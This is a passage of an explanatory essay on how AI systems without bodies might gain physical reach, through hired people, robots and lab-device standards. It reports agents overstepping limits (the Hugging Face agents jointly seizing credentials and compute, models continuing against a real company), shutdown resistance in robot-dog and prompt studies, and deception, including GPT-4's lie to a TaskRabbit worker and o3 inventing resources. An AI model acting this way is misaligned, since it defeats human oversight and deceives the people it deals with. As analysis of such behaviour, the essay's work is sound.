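The agents in the Hugging Face incident took over a rented computer in a data center to run programs and reach the internet. The computer is a physical object, but it gave them no camera or motor.

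The empty column is weak evidence that systems wouldn't seek physical access. A camera would have been useless for nearly all of these agents' tasks, where success depended on strings, files and scores, so the results don't show whether an agent would seek a camera if it needed one. A more informative experiment would give an agent a physical task, such as keeping plants alive, and leave an unassigned camera and heater on the same network. Researchers could then vary how useful the devices were and whether the rules allowed their use, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with credits and accounts. Somebody may also have already seen an agent seek such access in practice without publishing it.

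Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes the experiment that comes closest to involving a body. A language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog, which it controlled by viewing the camera feed and sending movement commands. When it saw a person press a large red shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had given the model access to the robot's camera and legs, so the experiment tested self-preservation rather than the pursuit of new access. However, it shows that a model may use an actuator in a way that the person who granted it would not want.

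### Why did the agents do it?

A system that appears to be seeking power may have misread the limits of its task. This explains much of Anthropic's three incidents, since the instructions contained a false statement about the internet. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. Because that conclusion let it continue the task, it is a weaker excuse than an ordinary mistake.

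Misreading explains the other results less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often stated that they were out of bounds. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed their 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 69 of those 83, the agent had opened a document stating the relevant rule before it acted. AISI's evidence is mixed, and the institute can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

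Prompts can also encourage the behavior. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, but that the rate varied with the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction. Telling an agent to capture a hidden string by any method comes close to giving it permission to look everywhere. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents in the same exercise overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

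Clearer rules make agents less likely to take the shortcut. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect, and it gave them an alternative to breaking the rule or failing silently.

Training that rewards finished tasks may also produce agents that keep trying after a person would have given up, and such agents will eventually try things they shouldn't. In SysAdmin, tasks that took 16 to 20 turns involved power-seeking 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for tasks that took five turns or fewer. Grok-4 Fast, which sought power least often, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed less than half of its tasks. About 95 percent of the agents in the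 Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model that METR describes as highly persistent.

It is still unclear whether training caused any of this. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace such incidents to particular reinforcement learning runs. In Alparslan's results, the same kind of training first raised the rate and then lowered it, which is a reason not to assume either answer.

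Persistence explains why an agent keeps looking, but the usefulness of the access seems to affect what it chooses. In *Instrumental Choices*, when the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8 percent of runs if it helped with the task and about half a percent if it was useless. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had tried the permitted route first. The greenhouse program would likewise have more reason to seek its own heater once the grower stopped answering.

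Telling the agents that the stakes were critical made no difference to how often they broke the rule, although an agent that weighs success against the wrong of breaking a rule should break it more often when success matters more. The baseline was only 4 shortcuts in 210 runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It is also possible that these agents weigh nothing and simply take the next available step that seems to move the task forward.

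Seeking access for one task also falls far short of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, which is that systems with different objectives would converge on seeking it. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The Hugging Face agents come closest to the predicted convergence. They had many different target programs, but hundreds of them worked together to get credentials, computers and internet access that would be useful to all. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as a means to their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. The agents' objectives also differed less than their targets did, because they were all trying to get a pass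 from the same scorer.

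## How far can a system without a body act through people?

One of the agents in AISI's exercise tried to get a person to approve its code, but people can also do physical tasks for a disembodied system. Someone with a phone can look at an object, move it and report back, serving as both a sensor and an actuator.

### One errand from start to finish

Suppose the grower is away, the greenhouse is getting cold and the heater has a manual switch. The program has an internet connection and some money. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people, is set up for jobs like this one. It divides each job into four steps: prompt, match, proof and payment.

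The program first writes the task: go to this address before 10 p.m., read the thermometer, turn on the heater if the temperature is below 12 degrees, and photograph the thermometer and the switch. It then chooses one of the applicants, who drives over, follows the instructions and sends the photographs. The site holds the fee in escrow until the program checks the photographs and approves the work.

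The worker also handles problems that the program's instructions don't cover. They can free a stuck gate or move pots stacked in front of the switch, whereas a robot would need the skills to do so.

Verification is the obvious weak point, because the program can check the work only through photographs. In the earlier example, a corrected greenhouse was worth 1 and an untouched one 0.2. Suppose an errand succeeds 65 percent of the time. Leaving the fee aside, sending one worker has an expected value of 0.72. If the photographs reveal every failure and there is time to send a second worker, the value rises to 0.90. If half of the failures come with a photograph that looks fine, perhaps one taken the week before, the program does not send a second worker in those cases, and the value is only 0.81.

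Requesters ask for proof, often a lot of it. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Nearly half required some action in the physical world. Thirty-seven percent asked for a photograph, 27 percent for video and 31 percent for something that identified the worker, but only 11 percent asked for evidence of where the worker had been. These figures describe requests rather than finished work, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings. In some listings, the photograph may also have been the task itself rather than proof that it was done.

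The worker has to trust the program as well. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report that one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application, so the researcher wasn't paid. Escrow offers little protection to people who do the work before their application is accepted. A program that treated workers this way would save some money but soon have trouble finding anyone to hire.

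Acting through people also adds delay. A wired switch responds at once, while a person has to see the message, finish what they are doing and travel to the site. When frost is coming, for example, sending a second worker is useless if they can't arrive before it.

People can also refuse or ask what the job is for. Few would object to switching on a heater, but more will object to an errand that looks illegal or very strange. A worker who sees only one small part of a plan, however, may have no reason to object.

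### Is asking enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that obstacles like these would do little to hold back a capable system. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of their book's online supplement, argues that being on a computer isn't much of a limitation if the computer is connected to the internet. A system could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or by asking its users. They compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

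The comparison with an imprisoned crime boss shows that someone can give orders without being physically present. But a crime boss usually goes to prison with an organization already in place, including people who have known him for years and fear what his associates will do if they disobey. A program that has just gone online has no such organization, so the comparison better fits a system that has already built one.

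Yudkowsky and Soares also give three recent examples. In the first, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, and many of them demanded it back, even though the model hadn't tried to recruit anyone. This is good evidence that people can become attached enough to a model to act on its behalf. However, they were asking for something they wanted anyway, and they only had to complain.

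The second example is weaker. According to the supplement, a language model caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Walfisz (2024), in *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade*, put the crowd in the thousands and attributed the false announcement to a website that publishes AI-generated news. But the site's owner said that a human writer had reused the details of an earlier year's event by mistake and that AI had done 10 or 20 percent of the work (*Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade*, The Irish Post, 2024). We have only his word for those percentages. Neither report suggests that drawing a crowd was a model's goal, and if he is right, a person made the mistake that brought people there. The episode shows that a false notice on an obscure website can fill a street, whether a person or a model writes it. It doesn't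 show that the crowd would have done anything useful, since people had come to watch a parade and the police asked them to go home.

### Events and shops

In the remaining example, an interactive storytelling event in a San Francisco park in June 2025, AI agents did ask people for help. The agents were part of the AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came.

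The agents wrote the story, made the sign-up form, advertised on Twitter and found a volunteer to read the story aloud. They were much worse at finding a venue, sending only eight emails to venues in 26 days. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, made up a budget, a phone and a contact list, and the other agents tended to accept its claims. All four agents then spent four days looking for a 93-person mailing list that had never existed, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The project's staff eventually asked them to pick a park instead of a venue, and supplied someone to film the event.

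The volunteer was Larissa Schiavo, who worked with an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. She explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was curious and was free that evening. She also thought it would be useful to have a precedent of people helping AI agents with something harmless. She suspected that most people would ignore the request as spam, or agree and then not turn up.

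Her account gives a good picture of how delay works in both directions. When she didn't answer an email at once, the agents discussed sending an urgent follow-up after 17 minutes. She then wrote three times and got no reply, because the agents were offline. The slides reached her less than an hour before the event, and the detailed guide they had promised never arrived. Most of the audience were people she knew. Afterwards the agents tried to thank her with a pizza, but none of the delivery sites would sell them one without a credit card. (A running club in the park happened to have three spare pizzas and offered them to the group.)

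Asking worked, but the person who agreed was unusually willing, the request would have been hard to object to, and much of the success came from her own friends. Novelty also helped, and it won't help agents that need volunteers once such requests are common.

The AI Village gave newer models a similar task a year later, this time with money and Schiavo's help from the start. The figures for the second event come from AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). Most of that page is a summary written by a language model, with a warning about possible errors.

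| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 26 days | 6 days |
| Budget | None, though o3 invented one | $1,000 |
| Human help | Staff, people in the chat, a volunteer reader | An experienced organizer for a week, plus staff and helpers |
| Venue | A public park | A rented hall |
| Attendance | 23, against a goal of 100 | 15, against more than 70 sign-ups |

The newer models had far less time to advertise, so the lower attendance doesn't mean they were less capable. They settled on a venue within hours and caught a wrong street number before it got onto the flyers. But Schiavo suggested the venue, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and found another printer when hers broke. The agents also had trouble keeping up with the live event. One took 69 seconds to respond to its cue, and another missed its turn. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three models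 confidently gave three different wrong answers about what it was.

Agents have completed some tasks with less human help. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents raised $2,000 for charity with help from people in the chat. After the project closed the chat to visitors, the agents made $200 selling merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed. AI Digest considers these later results almost fully autonomous, but many of the customers already followed the project. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer models raised less when they repeated the fundraising with full autonomy. Fundraising evidently depends on more than an agent's capability, and the helpers and audience of 2025 may have made a large difference.

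In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, long enough for mistakes to add up. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold some items for less than it had paid, was easily talked into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work reliably, so the losses came from Claude's management rather than its lack of a body.

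That was an early 2025 model, and companies are still running similar trials. On their company's page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman's founders mention an AI-managed laundromat as one of the experiments they hope will show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures.

### Hiring people through a website

An AI system that pays strangers should depend less on their goodwill. The first jobs on RentAHuman were small and often silly. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign stating that an AI had paid for it, and another of $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. A more practical listing was for someone to collect a registered package from a post office.

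Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every listing publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the launch. There were 303, with a median price of $25 per worker. Requesters had marked 37 as completed and cancelled 50, and 168 were still open. Only 14 required the worker to be in a particular place, so most of these jobs gave the requester no more physical reach than hiring an ordinary online freelancer would.

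Ninety-nine of the listings came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a web form. Of these, 52 used keys that RentAHuman issues to programmers, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools. Some were clearly automated. One account posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, and some listings required results to be sent to an address that only software on the requester's own machine could read.

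However, automated posting doesn't show that an agent acted autonomously. A person can write 20 job descriptions and have a simple script post them all in a few minutes, or tell an agent exactly whom to hire and approve each listing before it goes out. Some automated posts may also go uncounted, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor. The 99 listings are therefore a minimum for automated posting, but many or very few of them could be jobs that an agent decided on by itself. The site's own labels don't help, since 300 of the 303 listings carried the label "human."

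An account named "Bubo Dangerson" posted a listing that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and holes for cameras, and said "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. If the idea came from an agent, this would be a rare case of a system seeking physical sensors, and perhaps actuators, without prompting. But nobody outside the account knows whether a person asked for the listing or wrote it as a joke. The technical detail and rapid posting that Mehta and Deshkumar cite are consistent with an agent, but equally so with one whose owner had told it to get a body.

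Other listings were for more ordinary tasks. One automated system used people as sensors by hiring them to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. An account called "Clawdia" sought someone to act as an actuator by handing a cold drink to a particular person in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m.

Mehta and Deshkumar identify six kinds of abuse among the listings: credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. Their counts for the six add up to 35 listings, although they give 51 in their test of automatic filters. Seven simple filters caught all 51 and wrongly flagged one harmless listing, so the worst requests were easy to recognize. Both people and programs posted the abusive listings, and at least some of the programs were probably following a person's instructions.

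Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 percent, had been filled or partly filled. This can't be right, because in their own breakdown only 85 listings were assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 appears to count places for workers, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people. The listings offered 12,049 places, so the share filled would be about 2.4 percent, though elsewhere in the paper the figure is 0.8 percent. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 show no worker in any place. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters take the work and never pay, as in the Instagram job. That may be so, but a requester who had lost interest could also have marked a job completed, and one unpaid screenshot is weak evidence.

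There were more than enough willing workers, with over a hundred applications for every place filled. Just after RentAHuman launched, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looking for work there earned nothing. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but this is the company's own count and includes people who signed up and never came back. Its competitors have hardly any business. When YeckehZaare rechecked two of them in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

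YeckehZaare also found that 75 percent of the listings labeled as coming from an agent or bot required physical action, compared with 45 percent of those labeled human. One would expect this if agents mainly hire people for tasks they can't do themselves. But the 72 agent-or-bot listings, many of them for research fieldwork, came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody verified the labels. YeckehZaare therefore treats the difference as a hypothesis to test on new data.

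So a program with $25 could probably find someone willing to run an errand like the one in the greenhouse. Nobody has published how often such a person arrives on time and does the job.

### Persuading strangers

A program without money, or with a request that people might refuse, has to rely on persuasion or deceit. The best-known case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

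OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the episode briefly, and many retellings made it sound as if the model had acted alone. According to the evaluators, whose team later became METR, a researcher prompted the model along the way and operated the website for it because it couldn't browse. The model came up with the excuse itself. The episode therefore showed that a 2023 model could invent a lie that satisfied one worker, but gave very little evidence of whether it could have organized the errand by itself.

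*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more important result here because donors gave up money and acted in the world at the system's request, which reporting a change of opinion doesn't require.

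But a donation is one of the easiest things to ask of a stranger. It takes one conversation, the donor can do it immediately, and the payment shows that it was done. A fundraiser can also succeed when most people refuse, because any donor is as good as another. Keeping a greenhouse warm, however, requires a particular person in a particular place every night. If a helper turns up 95 percent of the time, independently from one night to the next, the chance of a month without a missed night is only 21 percent. Making the helper much easier to persuade doesn't improve those odds if the missed nights are caused by flat tires and flu.

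Assigning two independent helpers every night, either of whom can do the job, raises the chance of a perfect month to 93 percent. But someone then has to keep a schedule, pay both helpers, notice when one has stopped coming and find a replacement. This work requires a reliable memory, and the agents that spent four days searching for a mailing list that didn't exist would have been bad at it. Newer models may be much better, but a single persuasive conversation tests hardly any of these management skills.

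People who work for the system over a long period are also more likely to find out what they are part of. A donor never has to hear from the system again, but helpers who come back every night may talk to each other, ask for more money, or decide that they don't like the owner's plans and tell someone. An organization with an innocent purpose can survive such conversations, while one that depends on deception has to keep every worker from learning the truth.

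A system might avoid much of this by hiring an existing organization. The greenhouse program could pay a gardening company, which would find its own replacements when someone fell ill. The program would then need only a working payment method and a contract the company would accept. When the AI Village's agents wanted a hall in 2026, the project provided the money and Schiavo signed on their behalf.

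## How well can AI systems operate robots and laboratory machines?

An AI system that operates a machine itself doesn't have to find and pay a human helper who might not turn up, but it loses the helper's practical skill in handling problems such as a stuck gate. Since the 1970s, several philosophers and roboticists have argued that a program without a body can't have such skills. If they are right, a disembodied system would get little use out of a camera or a gripper.

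### Does intelligence need a body?

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI research of his day for treating know-how as a set of rules. An experienced driver brakes without consulting a rule. Dreyfus later called this kind of fluent response, made without deliberation, *skilled coping*. He thought it depended on having a body and needs like ours, because those determine what a person notices. He argued that rules can't do this, because a program would need further rules to work out which rules apply.

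Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, and so needs sensors and actuators. He called this the *physical grounding hypothesis*. He also argued that a robot that keeps checking its surroundings needs hardly any internal description of them.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad questioned how symbols could get their meaning from other symbols alone. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to an ability to identify things through the senses. But a lack of such grounding doesn't directly limit performance, as the laptop thermostat keeps the flat warm without any idea of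 what cold is.

*Moravec's paradox* is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers like an adult, but very hard to get one to see and move like a one-year-old. He explained that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had evolved in very little time. The paradox predicts that robot skills will arrive late, but not that they will never arrive.

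People draw two claims from this work. The strong one is that general intelligence requires a body, and the weak one is that a body makes some things easier to learn, such as how hard to squeeze a tomato.

David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that there could be a pure thinker, a being that has no senses but can still reason, for example about mathematics. His argument is about what is possible, and a pure thinker might still be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed text-only models what "left" meant in a small grid world drawn with characters, then tested whether the models could work out "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest could often handle related concepts it hadn't been shown. It had apparently learned from text alone how directions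 relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid world.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate thousands of words. The models' ratings were close to people's for qualities such as emotion, further off for the senses, and furthest off for bodily movement. Models that were also trained on images did better on the visual ratings. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that living things generalize well partly because the world can damage them. Their proposal is mostly theoretical, so it can't establish how well a system without such vulnerability might do.

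The strong claim now looks implausible. Systems with no body write software and prove theorems, and anyone who denies that this is general intelligence because it doesn't include catching a ball is mostly arguing about the word "general". The weak claim holds up well, and Xu's finding about images is what we would expect if it were true. But it is awkward for anyone who hopes that disembodied systems will stay that way, because if acting in the world is the most efficient way to learn about it, a system with a physical objective has one more reason to acquire a camera and a gripper.

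### From a plan to a moving part

Suppose the greenhouse heater has a network connection and the program has permission to use it. The program reads 9 degrees on the thermometer, decides that the plants need 15, and sends a command to the heater. Ten minutes later it reads 9 degrees again, concludes that the heater never started, and tries something else.

The second reading is easy to leave out, and leaving it out causes accidents. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), an experiment with robot dogs, one team told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds. Another team's table stood less than five meters away. The robot was not checking for tables, and an organizer had to grab it and switch it off. (People made that mistake, with a program largely written by Claude.)

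Unlike a heater, a robot hand doesn't take simple commands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics companies usually split the job between two models. A language model, the *orchestrator*, decides what to do next, and an *executor* turns an instruction like "pick up the cup" into gripper positions and joint angles. The executor is usually a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Companies tend to use fairly small language models as orchestrators, partly because large ones respond too slowly. The robot maker Figure used one with 7 billion parameters.

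A language model may take seconds to choose an action, which is too slow for tasks like catching a falling glass. One solution is to leave the actions that require speed to an executor. Another is for the language model to write an ordinary program that reads the sensors and moves the motors faster than the model could, while the model checks on it occasionally or not at all. Most recent successes use the second approach.

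### Passing the butter

Andon Labs designed Butter-Bench to test the orchestrator alone. Its robot was simple, a wheeled base of the kind used in robot vacuums, with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. A model could tell it to drive, turn, take a photograph, consult a map, go to a point on the map, return to its charger, wait, or message people. Onboard software handled steering and obstacles.

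The overall job was to bring someone butter. Six models attempted that job and five parts of it, five times each. Three people then did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
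| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in legs of at most 4 meters | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models tested, at 40 percent, while human operators scored 95 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 percent, a difference of one successful run out of 30, which is too small to show which model is better. The gap between the models and the human operators is much too large to be due to chance.

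Hardly any of these failures involved delicate movement. In the task about the missing recipient, the robot only had to notice that nobody was there and send a message, but no model did this in 30 runs. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then headed for its charger six seconds later. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions had explained what kind of robot it was. In the task that required planning a long route, models kept picking points in a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 percent on that task, but Sharrock and colleagues thought this was probably luck, because its failed attempts happened to nudge the robot around the corner.

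Some of these results are consistent with Dreyfus's criticism of AI, because the models knew the rules but missed what mattered in their surroundings. During testing, one model drove the robot down a flight of stairs, and it avoided stairs only after the researchers told it that it had wheels. In later attempts to warn people about stairs, a model drove closer to take a picture and went over the edge.

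Google had tuned one of the six models, Gemini ER 1.5, for this kind of reasoning, but it scored 27 percent, well below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems to count against the idea that models do poorly because they lack experience with robots, since training on robot data should then have helped. However, the tuned model responds about as fast as a smaller Gemini model and may be based on it. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

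The scoring was also a bit harsh in places. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it lost its bearings while trying to get a closer look and gave up. The test counted this as a failure, although looking again before answering is a good habit for a robot in someone's home.

All six models date from 2025, which makes these scores old.

### A robot dog, ten months later

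Anthropic has run the same robot test on two generations of models. In the first Project Fetch, in August 2025, two teams of four employees with little robotics experience each had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with their own software. Only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of eight tasks, while the other finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

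Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and laser scanner. There were several ways to do this and plenty of wrong advice online. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early, and the organizers eventually gave them a hint. Claude Opus 4.1, then the current model, could not get past this stage when Anthropic tested it without people.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the commands and told the model when to move on to the next task.

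| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Not all finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The comparison favors the model because it competed against beginners who had to learn about the robot as they went. A robotics engineer would have been far quicker than either team. But ten months earlier, the company's best model could not connect to the robot by itself, and its successor did so in minutes. This may be the most relevant part of the experiment for a disembodied system, which has to work out how to communicate with a machine it finds on a network before using it.

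Claude Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it couldn't control where the ball went. A person with a hand controller could, after a few mistakes, because people are good at seeing a ball drift and adjusting the next push. This closely matches what Moravec described. The gap may not last, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

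### Finding the doorway

A flying drone tolerates fewer mistakes than a robot dog. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs built a benchmark for using a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The benchmark has five parts: building a 3D model of the office from video, locating the drone in it, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them. Each part ran in simulation so that models could attempt it many times. To set a baseline, Andon Labs' staff wrote software for every part with the help of coding agents, and showed that the combined software could fly the real drone successfully.

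Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested, the earliest of which was GPT-4o. In ten simulated runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five parts, but on average Claude Fable 5 reached it on only three. Across the benchmark, models could do things consistently about six months after they could do them once.

The AI systems failed at building a 3D model of the office, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline. When Claude Fable 5 controlled the real drone, it followed its target more closely than the baseline software did. But errors in its map of the office disrupted everything that depended on the map, and it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

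Reconstruction may not bring the whole task within reach as suddenly as Anthropic, which calls it the missing piece, expects. If each of five parts works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only 59 percent of the time. A drone also can't make ten more attempts after it hits a wall. The setting was easy too, with a slow drone, a single floor plan and few people.

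Claude Fable 5 still did some impressive work. It estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees from the lines of grout between the floor tiles. A person in the room would not have needed to do this, and probably couldn't have.

### Hands

The executors learn how to move a robot's fingers, and none of these tests required a model to do that. The main question about the executors is whether they can handle objects and places they haven't trained on.

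*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the best-known AI models that control robots. Google's RT-2 represents robot movements in the same form as words, so its developers could train one network on both web data and recordings of robots. In 6,000 trials, it handled objects and instructions missing from the robot recordings better than earlier models did. OpenVLA, an open model, was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes and controlled several types of robot.

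V-JEPA 2 bears most directly on the dispute about bodies. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of video, with no chance to act. They then trained it on fewer than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, after which it could plan the movements of arms in two laboratories to match a picture of the desired result. The ratio was at least 16,000 hours of general video to each hour of robot video. Some experience of acting was evidently useful, as the weak claim holds, but a small amount was enough.

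These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so executors can probably do more now than these models show. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence also showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Success in a new kitchen is better evidence of generalization than success with a new cup on the same table, because nearly everything in the robot's surroundings is different. But the robot still made mistakes, and tidying a bedroom allows for small errors, such as a slightly crooked pillow.

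Anthropic has also built an index of how well robots can perform the tasks in US jobs. According to Anthropic's summary, robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of them. A possible explanation for the gap is that robots can do most tasks only after someone has arranged the room, objects and lighting to suit them. The second figure matters more for a program that has to pay its own way, because hiring a person would nearly always be cheaper.

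### The Model Hardware Standard

Many laboratory machines stay in one place and do one thing precisely, so the room is arranged in advance. But the machines lack a common way to connect. Each tends to come with its own software, so a specialist may spend weeks or months getting several to work together.

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it says reduces this work to hours or minutes. MHS is a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices, and any company's model can use it. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia. People choose which instruments to connect and what the agent should do with them, so this is purely granted access.

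The central piece is a *driver*, a program that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver lets programs use every device through the same few commands, mainly "read" and "write". In the greenhouse, a program could read the temperature or write a new heater setting without being written for the heater's own software. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format so that agents can find it.

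The driver also has to supply knowledge that isn't in the code. Someone who has used a robot arm for years knows how heavy it is and how close to the window it can swing. With MHS, they write this in ordinary language or let an agent interview them. The driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits. An agent can then send commands one at a time or write a script that runs several devices together.

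A limit in the driver is much better protection than an instruction in a prompt, because it still applies when the model misreads its instructions. But Zhu and Cai point out that a driver can't work out the correct limits itself or guarantee that its owner has described every hazard. If the grower forgets to specify that the heater mustn't run while the vents are shut, the driver won't prevent it.

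The feature that lets agents find devices saves technicians much work, but it could also show an agent a heater that nobody assigned to it. What the agent could then do with the heater depends on its permissions. Two days after the launch, Anthropic had not released the specification or a written security model, according to *Model Hardware Standard* by the IT company noze.

MHS can't reach a device without a programming interface, which rules out hand-turned valves and a lot of older equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Alek Kemeny of Anthropic as saying that the company is working with many device makers to build the interface into new products and add it to existing ones. Some old machines may be easier to connect than one would expect. noze reports that researchers took about eight hours to connect a robot arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader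 at Carnegie Mellon University, even though the plate reader could be operated only through buttons on a computer screen.

### 695 out of 700

The most detailed pilot comes from QuEra, which builds quantum computers. Its machines depend on lasers that must hold an exact frequency. A bump or a change in temperature can shift a laser's frequency, and the laser may then settle on a wrong one that looks stable. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to correct it, sometimes after driving to the lab in the middle of the night.

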